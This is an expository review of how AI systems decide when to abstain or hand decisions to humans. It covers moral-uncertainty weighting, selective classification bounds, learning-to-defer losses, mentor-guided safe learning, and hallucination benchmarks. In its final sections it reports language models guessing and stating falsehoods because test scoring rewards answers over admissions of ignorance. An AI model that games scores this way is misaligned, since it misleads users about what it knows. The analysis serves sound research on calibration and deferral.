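Liaw and Plaut assign zero to abstaining, which assumes a safe fallback. An example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia, shows how valuable a safe fallback can be. A doctor can treat a minor skin complaint with drug A, B or C. Drug A will relieve the complaint without fully curing it. One of B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. If a full cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −100, B and C each have an expected value of 0, so she should choose A even though she knows it is not the best drug. Abstaining is like choosing A if what happens next is tolerable.

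With one kidney and two patients, there may be no such option. If the system abstains and the waiting list determines who gets the kidney, the list can be treated as a judge with its own error rate and no handover cost. If the list picks the wrong patient 30% of the time, the expected loss from abstaining is 30 at stakes of 100 and 300 at stakes of 1,000.

People disagree about whether leaving a default in place is itself a choice. Many non-consequentialists accept what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls agent-centred constraints, on which the reason not to kill is stronger than the reason to prevent killings by others. They may therefore think that a system does less wrong by abstaining while a patient dies than by actively choosing the wrong patient. A consequentialist would count the two deaths equally. The price of abstaining would then depend on a moral question that the system may itself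 be abstaining from. This defence of abstaining is weaker for the developer than for the system, since somebody had to pick the default and could foresee when it would apply.

### Weighing moral theories by their probability

Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty have proposed ways to act without first settling which moral theory is true. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, argue that people should, where possible, choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a moral theory. Each theory's score for the option is multiplied by the probability that the theory is true, and the results are added up:

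EC(A) = Σ_j P(T_j) × c_j(A),

where P(T_j) is the probability of theory j and c_j(A) is its score for option A.

*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) gives the example of a lottery winner who may donate to a malaria charity or support close relatives. The winner gives a probability of 0.4 to an impartial theory, which scores the charity at 1,000 and the family at 10, and 0.6 to a theory of special obligations, which scores the charity at 40 and the family at 60. The expected choiceworthiness of the charity is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, and that of the family is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40. The winner should therefore give to the charity, even though the winner thinks the family probably has the better claim.

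In the same example, a winner who gives to the charity has a 60% chance of losing 20 units, which is an expected loss of 12. Even an infallible moral adviser would therefore save the winner no more than 12 units on average. If handing over the decision loses 13 units, the winner should give to the charity, even though that answer is only 40% likely to be right. Confidence alone is therefore a poor basis for deciding when to abstain on a value judgment if the stakes differ between theories.

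However, the result depends on how the theories' scores are scaled. Makins notes that a theory of this kind fixes only the relative sizes of the differences between options, so the same theory can be written with different numbers. Multiplying both of the second theory's scores by 100 leaves the theory unchanged, but the charity now scores 2,800 and the family 3,604. The winner should now support the family instead, and an infallible adviser is worth up to 0.4 × 990 = 396, which is 33 times the earlier figure.

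Makins describes two more difficulties. A theory judged almost certainly false can dominate the sum if it assigns large enough stakes to the choice. Some moral codes, such as the Ten Commandments, do not score options.

Ted Lockhart proposed settling the scale by making the gap between the best and worst available options equal for all theories. With two options, each theory's preferred option scores 1 and the other 0, so the charity scores 0.4 and the family 0.6. This removes any difference in stakes and treats all errors as equally bad, as Chow's original rule does. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that the method can also lead to a series of choices that every theory under consideration ranks below an available alternative, because it rescales each choice separately.

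Makins would replace the theories' scores with the agent's own desires. The lottery winner would ask, "How much do I want this option, supposing this theory is true?" The answers would all be on one person's scale. A hospital's system has no single person whose desires it could use. It would have to use the desires of the patients, the staff or the public, which brings back the disagreement that led it to abstain.

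Another option, known as My Favorite Theory, is to follow the most probable theory and ignore the rest. It needs no exchange rate, and it would leave a system no reason to abstain because of moral doubt, except perhaps in a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that it is reckless, because it would let someone who thinks there is a 49% chance that an animal species has moral standing inflict massive harm on its members for a slight human benefit.

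Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, hold that doubt about basic moral principles does not affect what a person ought to do. They think what a person ought to do depends on the true principles and on the person's beliefs about the facts. If they are right, moral doubt by itself does not justify value abstention. But a developer still has to set a threshold without knowing the true principles.

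### Constraints and hard limits

A developer may forbid some wrongs outright instead of assigning them a finite penalty. But almost any act carries some risk of breaking a rule. If avoiding a violation takes priority over everything else, even a tiny reduction in that risk outweighs any other benefit. A system built this way would defer to the human whenever the human was even slightly less likely to break the rule, no matter how many patients the delay harmed.

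The obvious remedy is to allow acts whose risk stays below a limit, such as a 0.1% chance of killing an innocent person. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the worry that any such limit is arbitrary, and it presents a case from Frank Jackson and Michael Smith in which a limit allows each of two acts but forbids doing both. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop a skier is to shoot. Shooting is permissible if the skier means to kill and absolutely forbidden if the skier is innocent. Suppose the limit is a 10% risk and each skier has an 8% chance of being innocent. Each shot is allowed, but the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 15.4%, so shooting both is forbidden.

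A system that handles many cases faces this problem on a larger scale. If it decides 10,000 cases independently, each with a 0.1% risk of a grave wrong, it will commit about ten such wrongs on average and is almost certain to commit at least one. A limit on the total risk would force it to stop early. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly notes that criminal courts are almost certain to convict some innocent people if they hear enough cases.

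David Enoch and two co-authors suggest applying the limit to each potential victim separately. Both shots would then be allowed, since neither skier faces a risk above 10%. Michael Huemer objects that this would favour exposing many people to risks just under the limit over exposing one person to a risk just above it, even if it was almost certain that someone in the large group would be harmed.

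Engineers also set hard limits instead of a price. They can cap selective risk and have the system decide as many cases as possible, or set a minimum coverage and have it make as few errors as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of policy as an explicit price. The system answers when its expected loss on a case is below some threshold, abstains when it is above, and may have to choose at random when it is exactly at the threshold.

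A limit on selective risk still implies a price for abstaining, and that price can change without anyone choosing to change it. Suppose a system must keep selective risk at or below 5% and receives 100 cases: 50 easy ones with a 2% chance of error, 30 medium ones with 10% and 20 hard ones with 40%. It can decide all the easy and medium cases, with 4 expected errors in 80, which is exactly 5%, and abstain on the hard ones. It then behaves as if the price of abstaining were between 10% and 40% of the price of an error.

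The next month brings 10 easy cases, 70 medium ones and 20 hard ones. To stay within the limit, the system can now decide only the easy cases and 6 of the medium ones, which gives 0.8 expected errors in 16 decisions. The implied price has dropped to 10% of an error. Nobody's values have changed, but 64 medium cases now go to people or to a default, and the 6 that the system decides are chosen at random. The random choice hardly matters for printed characters, but two patients with equally difficult cases could reasonably ask why only one of them got a human decision.

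### Asking for help when mistakes are irreparable

If a single mistake is bad enough, the aim may be to avoid ever making it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent with this aim. At each step the agent meets a case and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff for the step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, given that none has happened yet. The agent has to get through every step, so its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these payoffs. With a 99.9% chance of safety at each step, it has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

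Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Standard learning theory requires only that average regret per step fall towards zero, which allows any number of disasters as long as they become rare. Plaut and colleagues require total regret to fall towards zero as the planned number of steps grows. They also want the agent to ask the mentor about a shrinking share of cases.

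In the worst case, an agent must keep asking its mentor for help at a steady rate or it will almost surely cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible cases into many sections, where the right action in one gives no clue to the right action in another. An agent that rarely asks leaves most sections unexplored, so it has to guess there, and it guesses wrong in a constant fraction of cases. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but as they accumulate, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls towards zero. The mentor would have acted without any risk in the same cases.

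An agent can do better if the mentor follows a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn from examples. Plaut and colleagues also assume that what the mentor does in one case is nearly as safe in a similar case (local generalization). Their agent keeps a weight for each candidate rule, asks the mentor at random from time to time, and lowers the weights of rules that disagree with the answers. Before acting on a rule, it checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action in a sufficiently similar case, and asks if not. The agent rarely makes mistakes because it learns the rule, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. Total regret and the query rate then both fall towards zero as the number of steps grows.

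*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that should also earn reward, in settings where each action affects which situations come next. In its example, one untried action leads to permanently high reward and another to permanently low reward, and an agent without help can only guess which is which. With a mentor, and under similar assumptions, the average gap between the agent's reward and the mentor's falls towards zero, and so does the query rate. Plaut and colleagues treat reducing this gap, called regret, and reducing queries as separate goals because, they say, it is unclear how to trade one off against the other. Their theory therefore does not set the penalty for abstaining that Chow's rule requires.

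Plaut and colleagues also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. One reason is that the query rate may fall very slowly. If n numbers describe each case, the upper bound on the rate after T cases shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). Describing two kidney patients by eight features each takes 16 numbers, so halving the bound would take about 17 billion times as many cases. The actual rate could be lower, and they expect that starting with a set of recorded decisions would help.

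Two features of this theory suit value questions unusually well. The agent never observes its payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers, so it doesn't need later events to show whether a decision was right. The 2024 guarantee also holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, so people who disagree about how bad each mistake would be could accept the same policy, provided they accept the same mentor.

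That proviso is hard to meet. The theory defines regret relative to the mentor, so an agent with no regret shares the mentor's moral blind spots. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications without one. A doctor supervising a surgical robot can meet this standard, because people broadly agree on what counts as a surgical disaster. In the case of the donor under family pressure, some people would see a grave wrong in a choice that others consider safe.

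The mentor must also follow a fixed policy. In practice, a hospital's mentor would be whoever is on duty, and even one person's answers to the same kidney case can change from day to day. An agent that copies the nearest earlier answer would apply one person's passing opinion to later cases.

Local generalization raises the hardest problem. Two cases can match in every recorded detail except that one patient consented and the other refused, and that difference may determine what is right. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with X-rays: if the risk of cancer jumped once a spot exceeded 3 mm, a good encoding would treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as dissimilar. Their agent doesn't need the full encoding, but it must be able to measure how far apart two cases are. For a value question, that requires knowing which differences matter morally and how much, which the agent was supposed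 to learn from the mentor.

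## Training a system to decide when to hand over

The handover rules assume we know the model's chance of error on a case and, if a person receives the case, that person's chance of error. A developer has to estimate both from data. One common method ignores the human's chance of error and hands over a case when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. Learning to defer also estimates the human's errors, so it needs human answers as well as labels.

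### A threshold on held-out cases

Neural network classifiers usually end in a softmax, a step that turns the scores for the possible answers into positive numbers that add up to 1. A developer can treat the largest of these numbers as the system's confidence and let the system answer only when that number exceeds a threshold.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to choose the threshold so that selective risk stays below a chosen limit. The developer sets aside labelled cases that played no part in training. For a candidate threshold, the developer counts the cases above it, n, and the errors among them, k. The observed error rate k/n may be low by luck, so the method looks for a cautious upper bound b, which solves

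Σ_{j=0..k} C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ.

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j cases out of n, and δ is the chance of failure the developer will accept. If the true error rate were b, a sample would contain k or fewer errors with probability δ.

For a single threshold fixed in advance, 59 answers with no errors are enough to certify an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence. If three answers are wrong, the developer needs 153 answers in total. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm halves the range of candidates at each step and divides δ, the allowed probability that the guarantee fails, by the number of steps. With 5,000 held-out cases, the search takes 13 steps.

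They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that misclassified about 6.5% of images. They set δ to 0.001. With the error limit set at 1%, the system answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a limit of 5%, it answered 96% and got 4.9% of those wrong. *Learn then Test* (2021) later used the same kind of exact binomial bound for selective classification.

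*Learn then Test* demonstrated its method on the much larger ImageNet collection, with the limit set at 15% and the chance of failure at 10%, and repeated the demonstration over 100 splits of the data.

The bound holds whatever confidence score the developer uses, but a poor score lowers coverage because errors are scattered among the confident answers. On ImageNet at 60% coverage, Geifman and El-Yaniv found an error rate of about 10% when they ranked images by the softmax score, and more than 20% when they ranked them by how much the answer varied as parts of the network were switched off at random.

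The guarantee assumes that the held-out cases and all future cases are independent draws from the same source. If three ethicists label the held-out kidney cases, the guarantee covers only the system's disagreement with those three.

The choice of label also affects whether a model abstains on contested cases. Suppose 60% of people favour Patient A. If each label is one randomly chosen person's answer, a well-trained model has 60% confidence in A and abstains when the threshold is 80%. If each label is the majority verdict, the model can be almost certain of A and will answer. A developer who wants close moral questions to reach a person should therefore use individual answers as labels.

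When the labels are individual people's answers, the simple threshold suits this purpose better than L2D, because L2D leaves this case with the model, which matches such labels more often than a randomly chosen human does. But a low limit on selective risk may be impossible to meet. Even a perfect model of public opinion is wrong 10% of the time on a question that splits people 90/10, so a 5% limit restricts the system to questions on which nearly everyone agrees.

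### Charging for the human's mistakes

A threshold treats every abstention alike, however good or bad the person who receives the case. Mozannar and Sontag instead score the model and the human together. Let h(X) be the model's answer, M the human's answer and Y the label, and let r(X) be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it acts. The loss is

L = E[ 1[h(X) ≠ Y] · 1[r(X) = 0] + 1[M ≠ Y] · 1[r(X) = 1] ],

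where 1[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The system pays for the model's error when it acts and for the human's error when it defers. A developer can add a charge for each handover to the second term.

Neural networks learn through small parameter changes that reduce the loss. This loss can't guide those changes, because a small change usually leaves every decision the same. The loss stays flat until a decision flips, and then it jumps. Developers therefore train on a surrogate, a smooth loss that stands in for the real one.

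Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats deferral as one more class, with its own score in the softmax. It is the single-judge form of the loss shown earlier for several experts:

−log p(y) − 1[m = y] · log p(defer).

Here p is the softmax probability of an option, and training raises the probability of deferral only on cases the human got right. Once trained, the system chooses the option with the highest probability.

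This works because the average loss is smallest when each option's share is proportional to its chance of being right. Suppose that, for a certain kind of case, label 1 is correct 70% of the time, label 2 is correct 30% of the time, and the human is right 80% of the time. The best shares are then 0.39 for label 1, 0.17 for label 2 and 0.44 for deferral. Deferral has the largest share exactly when the human is more likely to be right than the model's best answer, as the ideal policy requires.

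A surrogate is consistent if minimizing it also yields the best decisions under the original loss. Consistency is easy to lose. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that choose both an expert and a piece of information to give that expert. In its example, one expert costs 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, and another costs 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without the information. But a natural-looking surrogate, which multiplies a loss for each choice, ranks the experts by 2√(uv), where u and v are an expert's two costs. The first expert scores 0.60 and the second 0.40, so the surrogate ranks the second expert first. This error comes from including the first expert's cost with the information, an option nobody would use, and more data would not correct it.

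Consistency applies to unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any policy. Mao and colleagues therefore seek a further guarantee for restricted models: if some policy the model can represent makes no errors, minimising the surrogate loss should find one that makes none. Mozannar and Sontag's loss does not ensure this, but Mao and colleagues construct losses for several experts that do. On value questions labelled with individual people's answers, the further guarantee does not apply, because people disagree with each other and with their own earlier answers, so no policy is free of errors. Ordinary consistency still holds, but it guarantees only the best possible agreement with the label.

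### Estimating the human's chance of being right

Deciding when to hand over requires estimates of both the model's and the human's accuracy on the case at hand. If a well-calibrated model is 70% confident, handing over helps if the human is right 90% of the time on such cases and hurts if the human is right 55% of the time. The human's average accuracy across all cases is a poor substitute for this estimate. For example, a judge who is right on 95% of common cases and 55% of rare ones, with one case in four rare, averages 85%. A system that used this average would hand over rare cases on which the model is 70% confident, lowering expected accuracy on those cases by 15 percentage points.

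Mozannar and Sontag's network gives an estimate of the human's accuracy on each case, which is the deferral share divided by the remaining share. In the example above, the deferral share was 0.8/1.8 and the remaining share was 1/1.8, so the estimate is 0.8. But Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, pointed out that nothing in the network keeps the deferral share below one half. The estimate can therefore exceed 100%, as when a deferral share of 0.6 gives an accuracy of 0.6/0.4, or 150%.

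In one experiment, a system was trained on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The system's estimate of the expert's accuracy exceeded 100% on 39.4% of the test images. Even with these values capped at 100%, the estimates differed from the expert's actual accuracy by 7.58 percentage points on average and tended to be too high.

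Their repair, called one-vs-all, replaces the shared softmax with separate yes-or-no estimates, one for each possible answer and one for whether the human would be right. Each estimate can take any value between 0 and 1 regardless of the others. The new loss is also consistent, and it cut the average miss to 3.01 points. The drawback is that the estimates for the possible answers no longer have to add up to 1. Verma and Nalisnick found no loss of accuracy on hate speech, galaxy photographs or skin lesions.

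The fault does little damage if the system only has to pick the larger of two scores, since the ranking may still be right. It matters when a developer weighs the gain from a handover against its drawbacks. If handing over is worthwhile only when the human is at least five points better than the model, an estimate that is off by seven or eight points can reverse the decision.

On a value question, a calibrated 70% is a forecast that this judge will agree with the label in about 70 of 100 similar cases. A developer can test that forecast like any other. The percentage doesn't measure moral insight, and presenting it to hospital staff as the judge's "accuracy" would mislead them. Response instability also limits how high it can go. If a judge gives their usual answer to a case only 86% of the time, a calibrated forecast for that case can't exceed 86%.

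Even with perfect estimates, the system is limited because it must choose between the model and the human. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the correct answer depends on two equally informative facts, such as a patient's vital signs and spoken medical history. The model sees only one fact and the human uses only the other. Each is right half the time, and no rule for choosing between them can do better. A model that also received the human's fact would always be right. The same problem can arise in a donor case if the software has the test results and a social worker has heard the donor hesitate.

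### Training in one stage or two

Mao and colleagues distinguish two ways to train a system to defer. In one-stage training, developers train the model and the deferral rule together. In two-stage training, they start with an existing model and train only the rule that decides where to send each case, with the model as one of the options. A hospital that rents a language model it cannot retrain has to use two-stage training.

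One-stage training, in which the model and the deferral rule are trained together, lets the model specialise. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases and a model that can draw only a straight line between the classes. No straight line can separate the classes in the larger group, but the human classifies that group perfectly. If the model is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups at once and may fit neither. With one-stage training, it can leave the larger group to the human and fit the smaller one.

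They also let developers strengthen this effect by giving less weight to cases the human gets right, although Verma and Nalisnick note that the surrogate is then no longer consistent. If the labels on a value question record the majority view, the human "gets wrong" the cases on which they dissent, so the adjustment would train the model most heavily to overrule dissenters.

Specialisation is also a problem when the committee cannot meet, because the model never learned to handle the cases it normally hands over. A two-stage system avoids this by keeping a model that can attempt every case.

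*No Need for Learning to Defer?* describes a method that works without training the deferral rule and begins with a set of labels that are plausible given the model's output.

In *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), the system answers if only one label is plausible. Otherwise, it picks the expert with the best record of telling the plausible labels apart. In a choice between Patients A and B, both labels are plausible in every contested case, so the system simply picks the expert who has agreed most often with the standard.

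### The human answers it takes

Ordinary training data consist of cases and labels. Learning to defer also needs the human's answers to the same cases, including easy ones that the system will later handle itself, because the deferral rule compares the model with the human on every case. Records of past escalations are not enough, since they show how people did only on the cases somebody chose to send them.

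Value questions take more work to label. If the label is the majority answer of five people and the developer wants to compare a sixth person's answer with it, each case needs six answers. At five minutes an answer, 1,000 cases take 500 hours. To measure how unstable the answers are, the developer also has to ask some of the questions again.

Researchers have found several ways to train these systems with fewer human answers. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) train one network on many experts at once. The network builds a numerical profile of an expert from a few of their past answers and the correct labels, then predicts whether that expert would be right on a new image. These predictions replace the missing human answers in the deferral system's training data. In the CIFAR-10 setting with the fewest answers, each expert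 supplied 20. Ramgolam and colleagues report that performance quickly approached that of a system trained on every expert's full set of answers.

Twenty answers from one person, taken alone, are too few to estimate that person's accuracy precisely. If 16 are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The method succeeds because the experts resemble each other in simple ways, which may not be true of moral judges. Each of the ten experts was a simulation that was always right on eight classes and always wrong on the other two.

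The method also learns from images without human answers, by heavily distorting an image and requiring the same prediction as before. A blurred photograph of a horse still shows a horse, but changing "agreed" to "refused" in a description of a donor can reverse the right answer. The method therefore has the same problem as local generalization.

Another way to reduce the number of expert answers needed is to have one expert answer every training case. Montreuil and colleagues' work on expert-conditional advice uses this expert as a fixed reference and learns how often each other option errs when the reference is right and when it is wrong. Suppose an option errs 10% of the time when the reference is right and 60% when it is wrong, and the reference is wrong on 20% of cases. The option's error rate is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. Because the reference answers every case, even cases with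 other data missing contribute some information. A hospital could copy the design by having one ethicist answer all the training cases and colleagues answer a sample. The reduction in answers needed would depend on how well one ethicist's agreement with the standard predicts another's.

### Judges who join, leave or change

Committee members change, and a system trained on last year's members should not have to be retrained from scratch. Ramgolam and colleagues' network can build a profile of someone it has never seen from a few answers. In *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, experts can leave, return or join without the others having to be refitted.

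The method in that 2026 paper separates what changes an expert's performance into factors shared by all experts and factors specific to each, so consulting one expert also updates the estimates for the others. This would suit moral views that shift together, for instance after a scandal over a pressured donor.

In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) study experts whose accuracy rises and falls, for example because of tiredness. Their network keeps a running record of whether the expert's recent answers were right and uses it in deciding whether to defer. It outperformed standard L2D on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech. In use, the system can check the expert only on cases it hands over, and it carries the last result forward until the next handover. On a value question, a single disagreement with the reference answer could therefore count against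 a judge in several later cases.

Dang and colleagues' system learns while in use and gets feedback only on the option it chose. To learn about the others, it must sometimes pick an option at random, either an answer of its own or an expert. In general, their bound on the average shortfall per case shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving the bound takes eight times as many cases. In the kidney example, the system would route some patients' cases at random, or even decide them at random, in order to learn.

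### Confidence that fails when conditions change

A threshold that meets its guarantee on held-out data can fail later if the mix of cases changes. Suppose the system errs on 2% of the familiar cases above the threshold and 20% of the unfamiliar ones. If 90% of the cases above the threshold are familiar, selective risk is 3.8%. If only half are, it rises to 11% with the same model and threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their bounds on images from the same collection they used to set the threshold, so their results do not show how the method performs after such a change.

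With value judgments, the right answer can change while the cases stay the same. If a hospital decides that past drinking should no longer count against a patient, applications look the same as before. Nothing in the input is unfamiliar, so the model's confidence does not change, and the system keeps applying the old policy without deferring.

In both situations, the developer should regularly label a fresh sample of cases the system answered. On value questions, the developer should also include some old cases. If people now answer those differently, their views or the membership of the panel have changed. If they answer the old cases as before and disagree with the system only on new ones, a change in the mix of cases is the likelier cause.

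### Underfitting with many judges

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that adding a competent expert often makes a trained system worse, though it should never make an ideal system worse, because an ideal system can ignore the new expert. They gave a classifier simulated experts on ImageNet, each specialising in a different group of dog breeds, and measured the error of the whole system. The table compares the softmax and one-vs-all losses with and without their correction.

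| Experts | Softmax | One-vs-all | Softmax, corrected | One-vs-all, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42.7% | 45.8% | 42.1% | 42.4% |
| 12 | 46.4% | 57.7% | 41.5% | 42.5% |
| 20 | 48.0% | 66.6% | 41.3% | 42.3% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to the usual surrogate, which rewards every expert who is right. Each of these rewards reduces the shares left for the labels. Suppose label 1 is 90% likely and label 2 is 10% likely. With one expert who is right 80% of the time, the labels get shares of 0.50 and 0.06. With 20 such experts, they get 0.053 and 0.006. The order is still correct, but the gap is so small that a network trained on limited data can easily get it wrong. Liu and colleagues' correction rewards only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right in each case.

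Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, object that this correction lowers the scores of the other experts who were right. In a synthetic test, a system trained with the correction never chose a rare specialist on cases that the specialist and another expert both got right. Their method uses a softmax for the labels and a separate yes-or-no estimate for each expert, so the two sets of estimates do not compete. It chose the specialist 99.4% of the time. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy stayed at about 92% with 8, 16 or 32 overlapping experts, slightly above the classifier alone.

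The two groups disagree about why the one-vs-all loss deteriorates. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the same crowding of shares. Montreuil and colleagues calculate that the loss's estimates do not interfere with each other, and attribute the deterioration to label estimates that need not add up to 1. Both groups found that the loss got worse as experts were added, so a developer who adopts it for its calibration should be wary of using it with many experts.

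This problem arises easily with value questions. Members of the public who judge kidney cases are largely interchangeable in accuracy, so twenty of them crowd the shares as much as twenty specialists would but add little skill. The simplest precaution is to treat the panel as one expert and assign cases within it by an ordinary rota. That gives up the chance to match cases to people, which is worth keeping only if some judges have relevant experience, such as work with donors under family pressure. If some do, the system should be tested for suppression of rare specialists.

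Montreuil and colleagues also show that the usual softmax surrogate weights each case by one plus the number of experts who were right, so easy cases have more influence on training. If the experts are eight judges and the label is their majority verdict, a unanimous case has a weight of 9 and a five-to-three case a weight of 6. The imbalance is moderate, but it gives less weight to the divided cases, which the system most needs to recognise.

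### Experts who exist only in software

Most of these results come from simulated experts. Verma and Nalisnick used programmed rules and trained models as experts, and Ramgolam and colleagues used ten programmed experts. Mou and colleagues simulated the expert in all three of their tasks, though for the photographs they copied how real annotators' accuracy rose and fell. Simulation takes few resources and lets researchers vary one property at a time, but they have to assume they already know how human errors are distributed.

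Some studies do use real people. Liu and colleagues tested two image datasets with answers from human experts and found underfitting there too. On one of them, the softmax system's error rose from 1.3% with two experts to 3.4% with eight, and with the correction it rose only from 1.2% to 2.0%. Montreuil and colleagues drew up to 20 real annotators from a human-labelled version of CIFAR-10, and their method had the highest system accuracy at every panel size. These experiments support the claims about training with many experts, though the task is still naming what is in a picture.

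A simulated moral judge would probably be too consistent. Suppose a judge's usual answer matches the label, and the simulation always gives that answer while the real person gives it 86% of the time. A model that is right 90% of the time should hand the case to the simulation but not to the person. A policy trained on the simulation would therefore send people cases on which they match the label less often than the model does.

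The hate speech benchmark comes closest to testing a value judgment, but its expert was also simulated. Before relying on a deferral policy for value questions, a developer would need to collect answers from the people who will receive the cases, repeat some questions on different days, and keep some of the answers out of training to test the policy.

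## Scoring systems so that abstaining is not punished

Mozannar and Sontag's method gives a system a separate output for handing over a case. A large language model usually has no such output, and whether its text is a verdict or "I don't know" depends largely on how developers scored its answers during training and testing.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that ordinary test scoring causes much of the guessing by language models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 60% sure of its answer has an expected score of 0.6 if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Even a model that is 1% sure does better by answering.

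Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, and a guess on the other 40 is right one time in four. The model that abstains on those 40 scores 60, while the model that guesses scores 70 and makes 30 false statements. A developer who goes by the score will prefer the model that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, a language model grades each response from 1 to 10, and the grading instructions may put an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains falsehoods. They doubt that adding specialised tests for false statements will help much while the tests that developers compete on still reward guessing, and would rather change how those tests are scored.

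### Stating a confidence target

Their proposal is to state in each question how sure the model should be before it answers. The instructions set a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. This is the same arithmetic as Chow's rule, with the price of abstaining set at 1 − t.

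The penalty is 1 at a target of 0.5, 3 at a target of 0.75, and 9 at a target of 0.9. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 for answering, so it should abstain. Under the usual scoring, its expected score for answering is +0.6, so it guesses. In the example above, a penalty of 3 lowers the guessing model's score from 70 points to −20, while the other model keeps its 60.

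Error penalties are an old idea, and several national exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the penalty, because no single level of caution suits every penalty. If the instructions give the penalty's matching confidence target, one model can score best at every target by answering only when its confidence is above it. They call this behavioural calibration. An examiner can check for it by asking the same questions at several targets and comparing the error rates, without asking the model for a probability.

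Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme treats all errors as equally bad. In the case of the kidney donor under family pressure, wrongly accepting was ten times as bad as wrongly refusing, so a test would need a different penalty for each wrong verdict.

### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge that penalises errors. At its launch, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, covers subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score counts right answers minus wrong ones and ignores refusals, which amounts to a confidence target of 50%. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

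At the start of November 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* gives a rate of 88% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, though the questions have changed since. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model in early November, still guessed often. According to Artificial Analysis, it got 68% of the questions right, but its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong, so its rate was about 69%.

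A model can achieve a low rate by declining almost everything, so a low rate alone is not enough to recommend it. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list, at 1%.

The size of the penalty can also change which model ranks first. Claude Fable 5.1 got about 68% of the questions right and 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and its rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. The table gives their approximate scores per 100 questions under three penalties.

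| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |

Either model might answer differently if the instructions stated the penalty, which is why Kalai and colleagues want it stated.

### What training does to abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Some of these questions leave out necessary information or rest on a false premise, and others have no known answer. The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstained.

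Model size had little effect on average recall, which was 66%, 64% and 68% for the Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Training for reasoning lowered average recall by a mean of 24 percentage points across two pairs of models. It fell from 66% for Llama 3.3 70B to 46% for DeepSeek R1 Distill, a version trained to reason at length, and from 71% for Qwen 2.5 32B to 43% for its reasoning version, s1.1. Both reasoning versions were nevertheless more accurate on questions that had answers.

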